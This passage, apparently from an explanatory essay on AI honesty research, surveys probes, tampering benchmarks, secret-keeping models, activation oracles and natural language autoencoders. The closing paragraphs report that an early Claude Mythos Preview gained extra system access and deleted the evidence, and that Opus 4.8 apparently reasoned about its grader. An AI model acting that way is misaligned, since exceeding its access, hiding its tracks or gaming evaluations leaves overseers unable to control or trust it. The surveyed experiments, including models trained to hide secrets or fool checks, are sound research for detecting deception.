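A common objection to the Scientist AI is that it is not an agent, and customers want agents. Bengio accepts that the code around the predictor could turn it into one, as with any oracle. He says people would at least know when they were building an agent, because they would have to ask about an agent's actions.

Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public ask only factual questions and block questions about how agents behave. Otherwise, somebody could ask what an expert chemist would do in their position to make an illegal drug. A second copy of the predictor would filter out questions whose answers are likely to cause harm.

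This line may be difficult to draw. A program could query the predictor on whether each of 1,000 possible emails would persuade a bank employee to reveal a password. None of these queries is about what an agent would do. If the program then sent the email with the highest probability of success, it would be pursuing a goal, even though every answer from the predictor was honest. The guardrail would have to detect the harm from the queries themselves.

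According to Wiblin, Bengio believes his newer research makes it possible to turn the same predictor into a capable agent without losing the safety guarantees. The July 2026 safety case covers only the predictor and leaves agents built on it for future work, so it doesn't establish this claim.

That paper contains no experiments, and it gives requirements for contextualization but no finished method. It cites one early implementation of training towards a Bayesian posterior, a 2022 program by Tristan Deleu and others that learns the structure of Bayes nets. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues said that LawZero was building the Scientist AI in stages and testing each component at increasing scale. Bengio and colleagues also suggest a cheaper experiment, further training an existing language model on contextualized data. This could show whether the method makes answers more honest, but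 it would not test a predictor that had never learned to imitate people.

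## What experiments on language models show

Researchers can score an answer only if they know the truth. To study honesty, they therefore build language models that hide a known fact or make a known kind of error, then test whether a method can recover the correct information the model represents internally.

Many of these methods use activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as the long lists of numbers that a model computes between reading words and producing them. A model computes new activations in each of its layers, one after another. Developers can look at every number but can't easily tell what the numbers represent.

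### From easy questions to hard ones

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the question contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. They started with eight models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models.

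Bob's mistakes follow rules. In arithmetic, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he answers based on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". The researchers had the correct answers to every question, so they could tell when a method had found the truth.

They then trained linear probes, which multiply each activation in a layer by a weight and add up the results to score how likely a statement is to be true. In the most demanding test, they trained the probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The model gives the correct answer on Alice's questions, so a probe could have learned to report either the correct answer or the model's answer, much as the SmartVault's reporter could learn to translate or to simulate a person.

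Mallen and colleagues measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A probe trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53 on his hard questions, which served as the baseline. A probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87 on her hard questions, which served as the ceiling. The best method scored 0.79 and so recovered about 75% of the gap:

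(probe's score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

When the questions were no harder than the ones used for training, the figure was 89%.

These probes mostly found the truth, although nothing in their training data required it. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, but those on later layers sometimes matched the model's upcoming output instead. Mallen and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing the layer using only questions whose answers people can check. Because they proposed it after seeing which layers worked, it may not carry over to a very different model.

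They also tested methods that need no labelled answers. One of these, contrast-consistent search, searches for a score that behaves like a probability, so that the scores of a statement and its negation add up to about one. In principle this method could be trained directly on the hard questions that nobody can label, but it recovered only 15% of the gap when trained on all the questions, compared with 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions.

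People can also use activations to detect a lie without learning the right answer. Mallen and colleagues recorded the usual pattern of probe scores on Alice's easy questions, then flagged questions whose scores departed from it. The best versions of this method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of about 0.95.

Bob is an easier case than a reporter that imitates mistaken people. The model has to work out the correct sum to give Bob's wrong answers in arithmetic, so that sum must be somewhere in its activations. Fine-tuning also rewarded correct answers whenever Alice's name appeared.

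Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built a test closer to the SmartVault. They generated short computer programs about a vault that contains a diamond. A protector and a robber each take several actions, and three checks then examine the vault's contents for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, and other lines of code force the checks for shine and the word "Diamond" to pass.

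A small model with 350 million parameters learned to predict the results of the checks. Its training data contained 5,000 programs without tampering and 20,000 others. In 10% of those others, every check passed even though the diamond was gone. The researchers ran the programs, so they knew where the diamond was, but they did not use this information to train their detectors. A detector had to give the genuine cases higher scores than the faked ones.

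Four detection methods did better than simple baselines, such as training a model only on the programs without tampering. One method uses failed attempts at tampering. If two of the three checks pass and one fails, somebody has probably tried to fool the checks and missed one. Researchers can train a probe to recognise these cases, then use it to look for the same signs when all three checks pass. Roger and colleagues describe the four methods in one place as nowhere near a probe trained on the true answers and in another as close to it, so it is less clear how well the methods did in absolute terms.

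The methods did worse on the other three datasets. One consists of stories about an AI that has to make a profit and may deceive an auditor. The opinion of a language model, GPT-4, was used as the "truth" for these stories. Looking for signs of tampering worked best on them but was far from perfect. Another dataset consists of computer functions that pass their tests but may still be wrong, and no method beat the simple baselines on it.

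Roger and colleagues point out that two of their datasets contain no failed tampering attempts that leave strong evidence. They also didn't train any AI to evade the detectors. An AI that tampered only when it expected to succeed might produce very few failed attempts to learn from.

### Secrets that a model won't tell

Later researchers often planted a secret in a model and then compared ways of getting it out. Cywiński and colleagues found that both careful questioning and looking at activations could reveal the secret word in their first model of this kind. They then made the test harder. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep three types of secret:

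- a word that the model gives hints about but never says
- an instruction in code that the model follows but won't reveal
- the user's gender, which affects the model's advice although it denies knowing it

The researchers used Gemma 2 9B for the secret word and the user's gender, and Llama 3.3 70B for the coded instruction. They first checked that each model could use its secret. A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret, with or without the help of an elicitation method. The baseline was an auditor that saw only a question and the model's reply.

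The most effective methods used only the model's inputs and outputs. One was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Another was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own. With methods like these, the auditor found the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. The secret word was much harder to get because training had strongly discouraged the model from producing that English word. Asking for the word in another language helped.

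Methods that used activations also improved on the baseline, but by less. When somebody asks directly for the secret, the model can refuse without using it, so its activations may contain no trace of the secret. These methods did better in ordinary conversation, where the model needed the secret to reply.

Activations seemed much more revealing in an earlier draft of the same study. The researchers had trained the models almost entirely on material related to the secrets, which left unnaturally clear traces in the activations. When they later mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, the advantage on the secret word disappeared. A secret picked up during ordinary training might be even harder to find.

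### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. It resembles the reporter in the SmartVault example, but it isn't attached to the model it reports on. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. Each oracle started as a copy of the model it would examine.

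For the three open models, the researchers give the oracle a question that contains placeholders, such as question marks, and add an activation from the examined model at each one. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the activation from the other model, the new value is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula keeps the direction of v but makes it as long as h, so that activations of very different sizes can go in without further adjustment.

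The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds. In some, it is given activations from a conversation and answers questions about the instructions behind it, such as whether the assistant was told to talk like a pirate. In others, it answers a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true. In the rest, it predicts up to 20 words or parts of words that came before or after the activations. Examples of this last kind need no human labels, so developers can generate as many as they like.

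Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on fine-tuned models whose activations the oracles had not been trained on. The researchers had planted all the answers. The table compares the oracles' accuracy with that of other methods that use activations.

| Hidden information | Examined model | Activation oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | Gemma 2 9B | 21% | 4%, the best earlier method |
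| Coded instruction | Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 52%, the best earlier method |
| Facts about invented people | Three open models | About 14% | About 5%, an untrained oracle |

The oracles also matched or beat the best questioning methods on two of the three types of secret from Cywiński and colleagues. They needed only one question, while the earlier methods used separate procedures for each type of secret.

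An oracle can miss much of what a model has learned. Researchers fine-tuned each model on facts about 100 invented people, such as a favourite food. The oracle then had to find these facts in activations from a prompt that gave only a person's name. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned models open questions instead, the models answered more than 80% correctly. Reading activations is therefore a poor substitute for asking a model directly when it has no incentive to hide the answer.

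Activation oracles also often guess, giving a definite answer on weak evidence, because Karvonen and colleagues did not train them to express uncertainty. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce both this guessing and the oracles' vague replies. They split a model's written reasoning in two and had another AI write questions about the second part, which the oracle had to answer from activations in the first part. With this and other changes, the oracle's overall score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 corresponds to chance.

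The improved oracles still often invent details. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and accept an answer only if at least eight replies agree. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions got an answer.

This filter removes guesses that vary from one attempt to the next. It would not remove a mistake the oracle made every time, so it does not protect against an oracle that consistently reports what people would believe.

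### Does the answer come from the activations?

An oracle that seems to report a model's thoughts may be answering from the prompt alone. Activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them, so an oracle could reconstruct that text and answer from it, as any other language model could. Researchers call this text inversion.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests whether methods that describe a model's activations in words reveal privileged information, meaning information about the model beyond its input. It does this by training a separate model to recover the input text from Llama 3's activations. Another model then answers questions from the recovered text alone. If it does as well as a method that uses the activations directly, that method's performance doesn't show that it reveals privileged information. The paper concludes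 that at least one task didn't require any.

The secret-keeping tests are less open to this objection because the secret word never appears in the prompt. Bauer and colleagues also found a task on which activations helped more than text. They asked why Qwen3-8B was about to change course in its reasoning and scored the answers out of 5. An activation oracle scored 1.26 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given activations from the last 50 positions. Qwen3-8B itself scored below 2.10 when it answered the same question from the full text. But 2.10 is still low, and Bauer and colleagues say that people can often learn as much by reading a model's written reasoning.

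### Descriptions without labels

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that doesn't need anyone to write correct answers. In a natural language autoencoder, a verbalizer describes an activation in words, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that description. Training rewards both for making the reconstruction close to the original. The paper reported that AI agents with this tool beat the baselines when they investigated a deliberately misaligned model.

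Like the reporters in a similar proposal for the ELK prize, a verbalizer could hide messages in its choice of words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an activation can be reconstructed well from a description that people can't read, or one whose meaning has nothing to do with the activation. An initial training stage and a penalty for drifting away from it keep the descriptions in fluent English.

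Text inversion is also a concern, since a verbalizer could score well by repeating the text near the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives evidence that verbalizers do more than this. It gives identical text to three models that share the same origin but hide different secret words. The verbalizer's answers differ between the three models, so they cannot come from the text alone.

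Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions reveal things that a model recognises but can't report. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, old books and essays by learners of English, and asked it for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. The correct answers came from the records that accompany these collections. They worded each question in 32 ways, and for almost every wording, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself.

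Reading the activations worked better here than asking the model, but the method was less successful at explaining why a model had given an answer. Bazzani and Mossing showed 30 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-8B with a black square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. If the model chose wrongly, they removed the square and asked again to find out whether the square had caused the mistake. The method's descriptions contained some information about whether it had, but neither better inputs nor longer training increased that information. They also cite a separate study in which several methods based on activations were no better than reading the transcript at predicting how a changed prompt would affect a model's behaviour.

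After the first 100 rounds of training, reconstructions kept improving, but the verbalizer's descriptions gave less information about a book's period and about how the model had solved mathematical problems. Training rewards the verbalizer for including whatever helps the reconstructor, which may not be what an investigator wants to know.

### Rewarding candour

Developers can also train a model to be more open about what it knows. To test whether this works, they have to measure honesty separately from accuracy. The MASK benchmark, which Richard Ren and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this by comparing each model's answers to two prompts. The first is a neutral question that establishes what the model believes, and the second pressures it to say something else, for example by giving it the job of defending a company. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

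In the same year, OpenAI tested a method called confessions on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After its main answer, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards this report only for honesty, and the report doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated. OpenAI found that the model often confessed to faults that its main answer had concealed, and that training made the confessions modestly more honest.

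Someone still has to judge whether a confession is honest. When the model has ignored an instruction or rigged a test, a judge can check by inspecting the work. If the confession concerned a diamond that only appeared to be safe, the judge could make the same predictable mistakes as anyone else watching the video.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes training a second personality inside the model to report what the usual one leaves out. Because both share the same network, the second personality can draw on the model's internal states without an external decoder. The paper cites earlier evidence that models explain their own computations better than other models can.

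The secret-keeping experiments are a reason to be cautious about all such training. Cywiński and colleagues trained models to deny having a secret, but some of the models revealed it readily when they wrote the user's side of the conversation. The training had changed what the models said as an assistant but had not removed the knowledge. Training for candour might likewise make a model open only in the situations its trainers thought of.

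Penalties for false statements can also make a reporter so vague that it says little that is false but people can't learn much from it. Bazzani and Mossing added a final stage of training in which another AI rewarded a verbalizer's true claims and penalised its false ones. A short stage made the claims substantially more accurate, as far as anyone could check them against the text. Applying the same rewards throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges.

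### Acting and predicting

Proposals for an honest oracle often start from a model that only predicts. Companies usually train their language models further to give replies that people rate highly, which could make the models worse at prediction. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after such training. The later versions were better at tasks and at writing long texts, but worse at predicting how arbitrary documents continue.

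Li and colleagues suggest that a model needs something like a plan to write a long, coherent reply, so it settles on a few likely ways to continue and neglects the rest. This makes its predictions worse. Suppose a letter might continue in three ways, with true probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. A pure predictor gives these probabilities, and its average penalty, measured by −ln p, is about 1.09. A model that has settled on the most likely continuation might give 90%, 5% and 5%. It would still write a good letter, but its average penalty would be about 1.84.

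The trained models may still have all their factual knowledge, since a model can be bad at predicting other people's documents and still give Paris's location correctly. The loss of predictive ability matters more for an oracle that is supposed to report probabilities, because a tendency to settle on one possibility would make its answers overconfident. This loss gives developers a practical reason to keep a separate predictor and build any agent around it.

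The comparison covers models from 2024 and one common type of training, so it doesn't show whether every way of making a model act has this effect. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) examines models that learn to predict the results of actions in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. At 710 points in these tasks, it compares the probability a model gives to what happened next with the probability it gives to a mismatched observation. It scores the model's choice of action separately. Developers could use measurements like these to check whether training a model to act has made it worse at prediction.

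### Do these methods read beliefs?

To test whether a language model is honest, researchers need to know what it believes, or whether it has anything that deserves to be called a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria that a pattern in a model's activations should meet before people treat it as a belief:

- Accuracy: it generally matches the truth on subjects the model has learned about.
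- Coherence: it fits together logically, so that a statement and its negation don't both count as likely.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it when it produces its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that meeting one criterion is not enough. For example, a probe could score well on a set of true and false statements because the true ones happened to be more familiar. It would then measure familiarity, and the model might not use what the probe found.

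The quirky models give good evidence of accuracy but less of uniformity, because Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each set of questions. A single probe that worked for arithmetic, geography and film reviews in one model would be stronger evidence of uniformity. Coherence alone was a weak guide, since contrast-consistent search requires it and still did worse than probes trained on labelled answers.

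It is harder to establish whether the model uses the knowledge that a probe finds. When Bob does arithmetic, the model needs the correct sum to produce Bob's wrong answer. But when Bob only looks for words such as "not", the model could produce his answer without considering whether the sentences contradict each other. If a probe still finds the correct answer in that case, the model may have worked it out and then ignored it. Mallen and colleagues tested for use by changing activations and observing the effect on the model's output. Patterns obtained by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones affected the output far more than those from standard statistical classifiers, although both kinds of probe recovered about the same share of the gap.

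In the activation oracle tests, the fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about the invented people correctly, but did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no. This inconsistency makes it hard to say whether such a model believes, for example, that a certain woman likes pizza. If it doesn't, an oracle that fails to find the belief has not made a mistake.

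The four criteria help rule out poor candidates, but they might not rule out a human simulator. A pattern that represents what careful people would conclude is usually accurate, is coherent, covers every subject, and helps a model predict what people write. It could therefore meet all four criteria and still be wrong about the stolen diamond.

### Tests that need an answer key

Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test questions that human experts can't answer, because they would have had nothing to score the answers against. Their "hard" questions involve larger numbers, less populous cities or sentences that were difficult for a language model. People can look up or work out all the answers.

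For the same reason, these experiments cover only narrow elicitation. None requires a model to explain a new concept or reveal subtle manipulation.

Researchers can imitate a gap in ability by using an auditor weaker than the model it examines, as Cywiński and colleagues did with smaller auditors. But the auditor had information about what kind of secret to look for, and in the gender test it only had to choose between two answers. Someone investigating an unfamiliar system might not know there was a secret.

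Whether knowledge is hidden can also depend on the examiner. Bazzani and Mossing gave the texts from their latent knowledge test to a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen3-8B was, so descriptions of activations had less to add. To test a stronger model in the same way, researchers have to find something that it recognises but can't report, and to which they know the answers themselves.

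Experimenters can sometimes use existing records to check a model's answers without working them out themselves, so they can test it on tasks where it may be better than they are. For example, nobody can reliably tell a blogger's age from a post, but the experimenters can score the model's guess if the blogger gave an age elsewhere. They could also score its predictions of events that happen later, or of experimental results they keep from it. This doesn't work for facts that leave no record, such as a theft that nobody will ever detect.

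Developers already use natural language autoencoders where they have no known correct answers to check the results against. According to Bazzani and Mossing, Anthropic researchers found cases where Opus 4.8 appeared to be thinking about how a grader would score it, although neither the prompt nor the reply mentioned grading. An early version of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a way to get more access to a computer system and then removed the evidence. The autoencoder's verbalizer described this as an attempt to avoid detection.

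The investigators could confirm from other records that Mythos Preview had removed the evidence, but not why. The description may well be right, and it gave them a good reason to look more closely. But a verbalizer might produce the same words because people usually remove evidence to avoid being caught, and the investigators had no planted motive to check the description against.
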